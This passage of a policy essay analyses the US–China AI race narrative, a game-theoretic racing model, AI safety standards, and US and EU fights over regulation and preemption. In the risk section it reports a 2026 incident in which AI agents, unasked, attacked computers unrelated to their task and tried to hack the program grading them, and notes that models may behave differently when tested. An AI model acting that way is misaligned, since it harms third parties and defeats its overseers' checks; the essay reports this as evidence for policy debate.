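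Wealth raises a similar problem. Amodei thinks AI could make the economy grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, but ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy depends on their work. If it no longer does, they could lose that influence while their country grows richer and stronger. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American national income in his day. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion before most of AI's economic effects had occurred. He also sees technology companies growing reluctant to criticise a government that relies on their data centres for economic growth.

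A country can therefore gain a lead in AI while its citizens lose control over those who hold it, although this does not make it safe for a democracy to fall behind. Amodei's remedies, which would strengthen what Bovens calls forums, include new civil liberties laws, oversight of military AI by branches of government other than the executive, and close scrutiny of AI companies.

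## What the race narrative assumes about risk

Almost everyone who argues about AI competition thinks AI is dangerous. They disagree about which danger to put first when reducing one increases another. Longer safety testing, for example, lowers the chance that a company releases a model it can't control, but also gives a rival time to catch up.

### Three rankings of risk

In the race narrative, the main risk is that a rival wins. Others worry more about losing control of AI, among them Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Accountability researchers usually give priority to the harm that AI systems already do, and Khlaaf and Myers West apply that priority to national security.

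| What comes first | Who argues for it | Who bears the harm | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival's victory | Trump, Aschenbrenner, Anthropic | Citizens of the losing countries | Comparisons of models and chips, rivals' plans, military history |
| Loss of control or another catastrophe | Rendall and colleagues | Everyone, including the winner | Theory, expert surveys, misbehaviour by current systems |
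| Discrimination, surveillance and error today | Khlaaf and Myers West, most accountability researchers | The people whom systems judge, watch or target | Audits, error rates, findings by courts and regulators |

People who rank a rival's victory as the greatest danger, including Aschenbrenner, often believe that winning would also reduce the other dangers. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 that winning would help to address AI's risks. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone else. The evidence for this ranking shows who is ahead more clearly than it shows how a Chinese lead would affect people elsewhere. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

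Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing. Two are familiar from older arms races. The United States might lose, or the race might cause a war. War could start because AI is hard to count and each side could believe it would win, or because a government that feared falling behind might strike early. The new danger is that people could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are, which would be as bad for the winner as for the loser.

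No such disaster has happened, so the evidence for it is indirect. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Later forecasts give much earlier dates, but a forecast of capability doesn't show that people will lose control.

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is more direct evidence. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that attacked computers unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in attacks their developers didn't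 want, but Amodei is extrapolating when he estimates how much worse a stronger swarm would be.

Evidence of present harm is easier to check. The Dutch regulator could count the people whose second nationality the tax administration had kept on file, and *Gender Shades* could compare error rates. But this evidence is available only after somebody has used a system on people, and it is little help in judging systems that nobody has built yet.

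The ranking of risks also affects who has to prove what. If the top risk is a rival's victory, a regulator has to show that a new rule won't cause the country to lose its lead. If the top risk is loss of control, a developer has to show that its current system is safe before it builds a stronger one. People who rank present harms first want an agency to justify using a risk score on families at all.

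### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model explains why competitors might take risks that none of them wants.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the higher score builds the AI first, and its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

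A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and that the leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

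s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. It assumes that the follower doesn't bluff by cutting its safety so far that winning would leave it worse off than losing. With a lead of 0.2, the rule gives these results:

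| Enmity (e) | Value of a rival's safe success | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader takes every precaution, the follower expects 0.5 from staying behind and almost 0.8 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader has to cut its safety in response, the follower cuts again, and they continue until the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower then expects 0.2 whether or not it overtakes, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins in every row of the table, but its victory is more likely to be a disaster when enmity is greater.

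The model gives some support for seeking a large lead, since a leader can choose complete safety when its lead is at least as big as the enmity. But a policy that widens the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If chip controls raised the lead (Δ) from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would still be 0.4.

The model also implies that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. Suppose that two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and that each team's capability could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the paper's formulas give complete safety. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster averages about 42 per cent, because teams that can see the race is close have a reason to take fewer safety precautions. Published estimates of how many months China is behind could increase the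 risk in the same way. This is an argument against publicising capabilities, but not against publishing what a developer has done about safety.

Adding teams usually reduces safety. With five teams instead of two, the same level of enmity, and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, safety falls from 1 to 0.4. Those five teams could all be companies in California. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, so removing China from the race would not remove that risk.

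### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the interests of everyone outside the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to a team whether it wrecks one laboratory or kills millions of people in countries with no AI industry. A bystander who didn't care which team won would want complete safety in every row of the table, but the teams have no reason to consider what that bystander wants. The model also counts an AI as a success if it does what its owner intended, even if the owner intended to spy on a minority.

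The model has no regulator either, but one is easy to add to the example with an enmity of 0.5. If a law made both teams keep their safety at 0.8 or higher, the follower could no longer overtake a leader that took every precaution, so the leader could be completely safe and still win. If the law applied only to the leader, the follower would win with a safety of just under 0.6. The chance of disaster would then be about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without the law. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider these cases, and the results depend on the numbers chosen for the example. Still, a rule that binds only one side can make that side lose the race and also reduce the danger. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how bad the rival's victory would be.

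Several other simplifications favour the race narrative. The narrative assumes that the race has a finish line and one winner, which is doubtful for AI. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a system that fails less often may also be more useful. It also assumes that a team that takes reckless risks never has to answer to a court or its customers.

### What hostile talk can do

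Aschenbrenner's statement that the free world's survival is at stake amounts to a claim that e is close to 1. In the model, a president or chief executive who comes to believe this will accept more risk, even if nobody's technology has changed. Hostile rhetoric therefore increases risk-taking if it raises e. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

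The claim that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster might also be true, in which case calmer language would not make that victory any better. The model shows what follows from high enmity, but not whether the enmity is a mistake.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against race rhetoric in 2018 and separated the risks of the narrative from the risks of an actual race. The risks they considered included reduced safety, weaker governance and conflict between states. They also discussed how researchers could respond, and suggested describing the rush to build powerful AI in ways that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

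Their distinction was easier to apply in 2018, when governments had mostly talked. By 2026 the United States had restricted chip sales for four years and China was building its own supply chain, so changing the language alone would leave much of the rivalry in place. The effect of rhetoric on safety is also largely unmeasured. Researchers could compare how long laboratories test their models before and after a rival's release, and check whether the tests get shorter when politicians talk more about winning. But it would be hard to separate commercial pressure from fear of China, because both tend to rise when a competitor releases a good model.

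### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that prioritising safety makes a country lose its lead. They point out that the United States developed its methods for analysing nuclear risk during the Cold War, and argue that those methods made its infrastructure and armed forces more dependable. Their argument conflicts with the racing model, which subtracts safety from capability (c − s).

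Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding to accept it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the everyday risks people normally accept. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and society should decide what is acceptable. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy.

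Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now make such decisions through "safety revisionism", their name for replacing established methods and terms with weaker ones that sound the same. One example is the "safety case". In established engineering, somebody first sets a threshold. At the third level of one common four-level scale, for example, a protective function such as an automatic shut-off may fail no more than once in 1,000 times it is needed. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold in a particular use and setting.

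Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same term but describes a robustness target "set based on a safety case", so the safety case helps set the target it should be testing. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise proposals in which a developer argues that its model won't try to "strategically undermine" safety measures but doesn't define the phrase or state an acceptable failure rate. An engineer can reject a shut-off that fails five times in 1,000 tests, but it is much less clear what test result would make a company withdraw its claim about a model.

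They think the race narrative also changes whose harm counts. Starr described a way of valuing risk that gives extra weight to harm concentrated on one person, so that disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Autocracies and armies give more weight to the welfare of the regime or the organisation as a whole. An official who justifies errors by pointing to the country's lead over China is closer to that view, and somebody a system wrongly identifies as a target gets little consideration under it.

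The argument is strongest for specific uses. Regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, not for vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model is fit to help choose military targets. The evidence that revisionism has already lowered military standards is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West cite programmes such as the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which evaluated models by their general capabilities, but this shows a change of method more clearly than a change in how often systems fail.

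### What catastrophic-risk researchers can answer

Khlaaf and Myers West treat the arms race and "existential" risk as a joint pretext for adopting AI quickly. That description fits some companies but not Rendall and colleagues, who use the possibility of extinction to argue against racing. They want the United States to put AI safety first and avoid provoking China. They also agree that current measurements of AI's capabilities are imprecise, unscientific and often wrong.

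The main disagreement is about risks that nobody can yet express as a failure rate. Rendall and colleagues think any analysis of the race that ignores loss of control is "drastically incomplete". An engineer can estimate how often a shut-off fails by testing it 1,000 times, because it has only one function, but a general-purpose AI system has many and may behave differently when it is being tested. If its first serious failure could be a catastrophe, waiting for accident statistics would be unwise. On this view, tests of whether a model can hack computers or evade its safeguards are early attempts to identify the hazards.

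The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident makes this reply more persuasive. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West described concern about the autonomy of AI models as speculative. A year later, AI agents had carried out attacks that nobody requested. But their complaint about who sets the threshold still applies. Companies still largely decide for themselves how much risk of another such attack is acceptable, and the people who would suffer from it have little say.

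### Amodei's proposal and Trump's answer

In September 2026 the conflict between these rankings became a public argument about whether to slow down. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". One of his posts received 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

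Four days later, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, citing the growing role of AI in building its successors and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

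His plan has three steps, which could happen in a different order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

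Amodei still aimed to stay ahead of China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also used the essay to ask Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. In the racing model's terms, he wanted to protect the lead, Δ, and use some of it for safety. That can work if the controls raise enmity by less than they widen the lead.

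Trump answered on 13 September, during a visit to his golf resort in Ireland. Superville and Tang report that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were talking about "things that won't happen", and said he wanted to keep the American lead. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president". A president can restrain a company, but Trump's formula doesn't specify what a company would have to explain to the president or who would check the president's judgement.

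Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump also portrayed the push for a slowdown as such a conspiracy. The accusation is hard to reconcile with an essay that called for tighter controls on China. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found Congress divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation and global cooperation were both unlikely before a serious incident.

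Karpf instead questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Outside evaluators would partly answer this objection because they could tell the public whether a company had kept its promises, but they could not by themselves give the public a say in what those promises should be.

### China's reaction and the September summit

China's commerce ministry criticised the essay and, in Stan's summary, called the plan a Cold War script. Hsiao reports that Chinese state media called it a strategy of containment. They had some reason to, since the plan asked China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted its access to chips. European governments replied that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had said he was not proposing a halt.

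The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

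Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) says that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement refers only to AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. The article describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs".

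The terms Xinhua announced include no limit on development and no common safety standard. Still, China accepted the agreement while American chip controls were in force, which is evidence that rivalry does not rule out cooperation. An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate, but it would not help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a job.

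Trump's own policy remained closer to self-regulation. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

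In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He welcomed the incident channel and still wanted export controls, but he now also asked for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House accord recommended similar steps to other companies.

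The evaluators also matter to the agreement with China, because a government can use an incident channel only if it learns of an incident in time, and reporting incidents would be part of the evaluators' job. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can decline to let the evaluators in.

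## How competition with China is used as an argument against regulation

Since at least 2018, technology companies and their allies have argued that rules slow American developers down and so help China. Any law that makes AI companies accept outside testing, as Amodei proposed in November 2026, will meet this argument. The argument concerns a rule's effect on speed, not the harm the rule would prevent, so it can be used against almost any duty, such as testing a model before release, telling people that software has judged them, or paying authors whose books went into the training data.

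### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will be much more secure than its rivals.
2. The proposed rule would slow American developers enough to endanger their lead.
3. China would not slow its own developers by a similar amount.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

Therefore, the United States should not adopt the rule.

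People who cite competition with China to oppose a rule usually don't say how much the rule would slow AI developers down, though that is the easiest part of the argument to check. The effect varies a great deal from rule to rule. A six-month licensing review could erase much of a laboratory's lead, while requiring employers to tell applicants about software that scores them takes no chips or engineers away from the laboratories training the most powerful models.

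In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri summarizes it as the claim that every month of extra speed does more for national security than removing any risk through early oversight would, so governments should win the race first and regulate afterwards. But nobody agrees on where the race ends, so it is unclear when regulation would begin.

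### Facial recognition, antitrust and privacy

Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies. His warning came after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. The rules at stake were limits on what a company could do with people's faces and personal information. Zuckerberg was answering questions, not opposing a particular bill, so it is hard to say what the argument achieved. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, still fined Facebook $5 billion the following year over its handling of users' data.

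The AI Now Institute has traced the same argument in debates over antitrust and privacy. Opponents of new antitrust laws warned that breaking up the largest American companies would help their Chinese rivals, and opponents of privacy laws warned that Chinese developers would have more personal data to train on. The antitrust version depends on the assumption that one very large company advances a country's technology faster than several smaller ones would. The privacy version depends on the assumption that training on the data a law would protect makes AI more capable, which is more plausible for facial recognition than for a model that writes software.

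### California's SB 1047

In 2024 opponents of regulation had a much more specific target in California's SB 1047, the first American proposal to make developers of the most powerful models test them for safety before release. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance.

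Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. This objection was not about China, though the campaign about China may have added to the pressure on him.

California adopted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the companies to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. It kept SB 1047's disclosure requirement but dropped the requirements for testing and audits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls SB 53 "light-touch" by design and observes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare, general description of its practices. New York and Illinois later passed laws with much the same disclosure rules, and Illinois also required audits.

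### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that the country would beat China through innovation and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

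The ban would have left general laws in place, so a person harmed by an AI system could still have sued for negligence. But it would have stopped states from enforcing laws written specifically for AI, including requirements to audit a system or disclose its use. Bullock writes that the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Many of the senators who voted to remove it also talked about a race with China, so they evidently didn't think the race required giving up their own states' laws.

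### What the companies asked for

The companies had made similar requests two months earlier, in their comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI argued that state rules could create "burdensome compliance requirements" that would hurt the country's competitiveness and security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. A company in such a partnership might explain itself to officials, but it would face no penalty for refusing.

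OpenAI also linked its request for looser copyright rules to competition with China. That request concerned compensation, because a developer that may train on books and articles without permission does not need to pay the people who wrote them.

Google wanted a federal law to override state laws on the most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system quickly. A company can therefore cite competition with China while asking for more government testing.

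The White House adopted the idea of putting pressure on state AI laws. It is hard to credit the companies with this, because Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI before they sent in their comments. They also did not get everything they wanted, since Trump later listed respect for copyright among the aims of the national framework he had in mind.

### Trump's order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order does not name China, but Trump did in a statement included in the White House's fact sheet about the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy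 Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Without one federal standard in place of 50 state ones, he said, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

Trump's order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones, and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

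He asked his advisers to draft the legislation so that it would not override state laws on child safety or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. A state could therefore still set strict rules for its own benefits office's use of risk scores like the one that caused the Dutch scandal.

The order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination". Trump argued that the law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes between protected groups. This objection is unrelated to speed or to competition with China.

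xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version that relies mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

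Colorado is the clearest case here of a state dropping accountability duties it had already enacted. The lawsuits probably contributed, although Colorado's legislature had amended the law before. People rejected by an algorithm may now learn that a company used one, but the notice doesn't show whether the company tested it for discrimination.

### Preemption in December 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law to preempt, or override, state AI rules. In March the White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, has said that the U.S. president doesn't have that authority either. No court had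 yet settled the matter.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the main effort in Congress. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the Act's federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but opposed the draft as written because it would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Courts had never interpreted that phrase, so nobody could be sure which state laws would survive.

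In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit |
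| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Also give a government-licensed assessor continuing access to check whether risks are under control |

A company that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose their own new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how employers, landlords and others use AI.

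The penalties would punish a company without compensating anyone it had harmed. Victims would still rely on ordinary liability law, which the bill preserves.

Obernolte also appealed to competition, promising that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was promoting audits with the same goal that others had used to argue against them.

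On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. This may be easier to pass after Democrats take control of the House in January, but it would give up much of the uniformity that companies want.

### Europe's delay

The European Union also has postponement plans. In April 2025 the European Commission asked how it could reduce the burden of the AI Act, especially on "smaller innovators". In its action plan for AI that month, the Commission stressed that Europe needed to become more competitive.

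In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission presented as a way to simplify European law and make companies more competitive. But the Commission's specific reason for delaying these rules was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

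### Abiri's three tests

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that removing rules would make a country safer only if its lead lasted, regulation slowed innovation substantially, and the extra speed brought more security than it took away. Abiri doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security or ask whether countries are really racing.

The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models weakens the argument against regulation but doesn't refute it. Abiri uses the gap to argue that if a rival catches up within months, a country has accepted lasting risks for a brief advantage. But a short lead could still matter a great deal if AI starts improving itself, and Abiri accepts that taking those risks might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits.

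### Does regulation slow innovation?

Abiri's answer is that well-designed rules often help. The evidence comes from several fields, and the comparisons behind it differ.

| Field | What Abiri reports | What the evidence compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British financial technology | Companies in a supervised trial scheme got authorisation 40% faster, and those that completed it received 6.6 times more investment | Companies in the scheme and other regulated companies |
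| Environmental law | An analysis of 58 studies found that rules drive innovation | Stricter and looser environmental rules |
| US drug approval | The median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 | The same regulator before and after reforms |
| IBM's data standards | Clearing outside data for use took 58% less time, and internal data 62% less | One company before and after it adopted the standards |
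| Investor survey | 57% called clear regulation the main catalyst for growth | Opinions about digital assets |
| Chinese generative AI | Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval, and most leading models later took weeks | Earlier and later companies under the same rules |

None of these compares AI developers under a safety rule with similar developers without one. The British and American examples show that a well-run regulator is better than a slow one, but not that a regulated company moves faster than an unregulated one. Even the improved drug review, at nearly ten months, would use up a lead of several months if AI companies had to go through it before every release.

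The British scheme also selected its participants. Investors may have preferred those companies because they were already better, so the scheme may not account for all of the extra money. IBM reported on its own products and practices, and the survey on digital assets provides no direct evidence about AI.

Abiri suggests that the strongest evidence may come from environmental law. According to the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, a strict standard can push a company to find savings it had overlooked, because pollution is often wasted material or energy. If the rule sets a goal and leaves the method open, those savings may exceed the cost of complying. Abiri's main example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which helped create a market for Tesla.

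That rule required the very product that Abiri credits it with producing. A law requiring audits of hiring software might similarly produce better ways to detect discrimination, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a more capable model, and the race narrative is about capability. Abiri also describes the 58 studies somewhat inconsistently, treating them as evidence about innovation in the main text but describing a finding about productivity in a footnote. Another review that Abiri cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and encourage cleaner technology. This is good evidence that regulation needn't be ruinous, but not that it makes an industry faster.

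### What AI rules cost

There is little direct evidence on what AI rules cost, and most of it comes from interested parties or from forecasts. In 2021, before Europe's AI Act was final, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that compliance work and formal assessments under the law would add substantial overhead to AI spending.

Baidu's six-month wait is better evidence because it is a real case. It also complicates Abiri's argument, because it shows that a rule can delay a leading AI product by about as long as the gap between the leading countries. The later approvals suggest that much of the delay came from a new procedure that neither side knew how to use. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

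A laboratory that must wait for permission to sell one model can still train the next, although it loses revenue and learns less from users. A rule that stopped training would be much more serious for a country trying to keep its lead. Opponents of regulation often count both restrictions as "slowing down".

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that Europe's privacy law has imposed real costs, especially on smaller companies. But she attributes most of Europe's technology gap with the United States to other causes, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. If she is right, copying American privacy law would do little to help Europe produce a company like Google.

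California's SB 53 could provide better evidence about AI itself. Researchers could compare how many staff the companies assign to compliance, and how long they take to release a finished model, before and after the law took effect in January 2026. xAI's brief document suggests that complying can take little effort because the law doesn't require a company to tell the public very much.

### Does speed bring security?

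Abiri's last test concerns the dangers that deregulation would leave in place. In the near term, these are disinformation and cyberattacks. Governments could reduce them by requiring labels that record where an image came from, making platforms disclose how they rank content, and holding platforms liable for foreseeable harm. Within a few years, AI might help more people make biological weapons, so governments would want developers to test models and laboratories to screen DNA orders. Further ahead, an AI system with military powers might escape control, with no reliable way to recall it.

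Some of these examples are overstated. Abiri says that labels can help software identify fakes with over 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure comes from OpenAI's tool for detecting images made by its own generator, DALL·E. A hostile government can use a different generator and leave the label off.

Still, a rule that stops criminals from using an American model to attack American hospitals adds to national security, even if it also slows the developer. Anyone who opposes the rule on security grounds has to compare the two effects. Abiri also answers the claim that democracies must build powerful AI first to make it safe. A rival doesn't need to win the race if it can steal or copy an unprotected system, so developing AI quickly without security precautions could arm that rival.

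But many accountability rules would do little to strengthen or weaken security. The reason to test a tenant-screening program for bias is that it can unfairly deny someone a home. Such testing won't prevent a cyberattack, and Abiri's framework gives no reason to require it. Defending every rule on national security grounds would mean accepting the assumptions in the race narrative about which harms count.

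### The case for fewer or more uniform rules

Some arguments for preemption don't depend on exaggerating China's strength. The White House says state legislatures have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. A large company can hire lawyers to follow them all, but a start-up may not be able to. If a company can't build a separate model for each state, the strictest state in effect makes policy for the whole country, including people who couldn't vote for its legislators.

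Most bills never become law, so counting them overstates the conflict between state laws. Bullock finds that the disclosure provisions for frontier models in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. Conflicts are more likely where states define discrimination differently or require incompatible tests.

Bullock's better argument for national rules is that states lack the staff and expertise to run their own. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and the legal standards are vague, so an auditor can win business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, and remove auditors that approved everything. This supports replacing state laws with stronger federal ones, but not removing state laws before Congress has passed a replacement.

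Fixed costs are also a serious concern because they take a larger share of a small company's budget. An audit and its paperwork costing $500,000 a year would take 0.05 per cent of a $1 billion AI budget, but 25 per cent of a start-up's $2 million budget. Abiri concedes that something similar happened after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines.

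The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting smaller developers from its most expensive duties. That makes sense for catastrophic risk if only very costly models can cause a catastrophe. The exemption works less well for hiring or welfare software, where a company with ten employees can sell a faulty program to a government that uses it on a million people. For those systems, the number of people affected would be a better threshold than the developer's budget.

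The hardest objection to answer is that a rule may bind only one side and let a less careful rival win, as can happen in the racing model. China's binding AI rules mainly cover services offered to the public, and its regulators dropped a proposal to license all generative AI in advance when they finalized their 2023 rules. Americans therefore can't assume that Beijing would match a U.S. limit on training.

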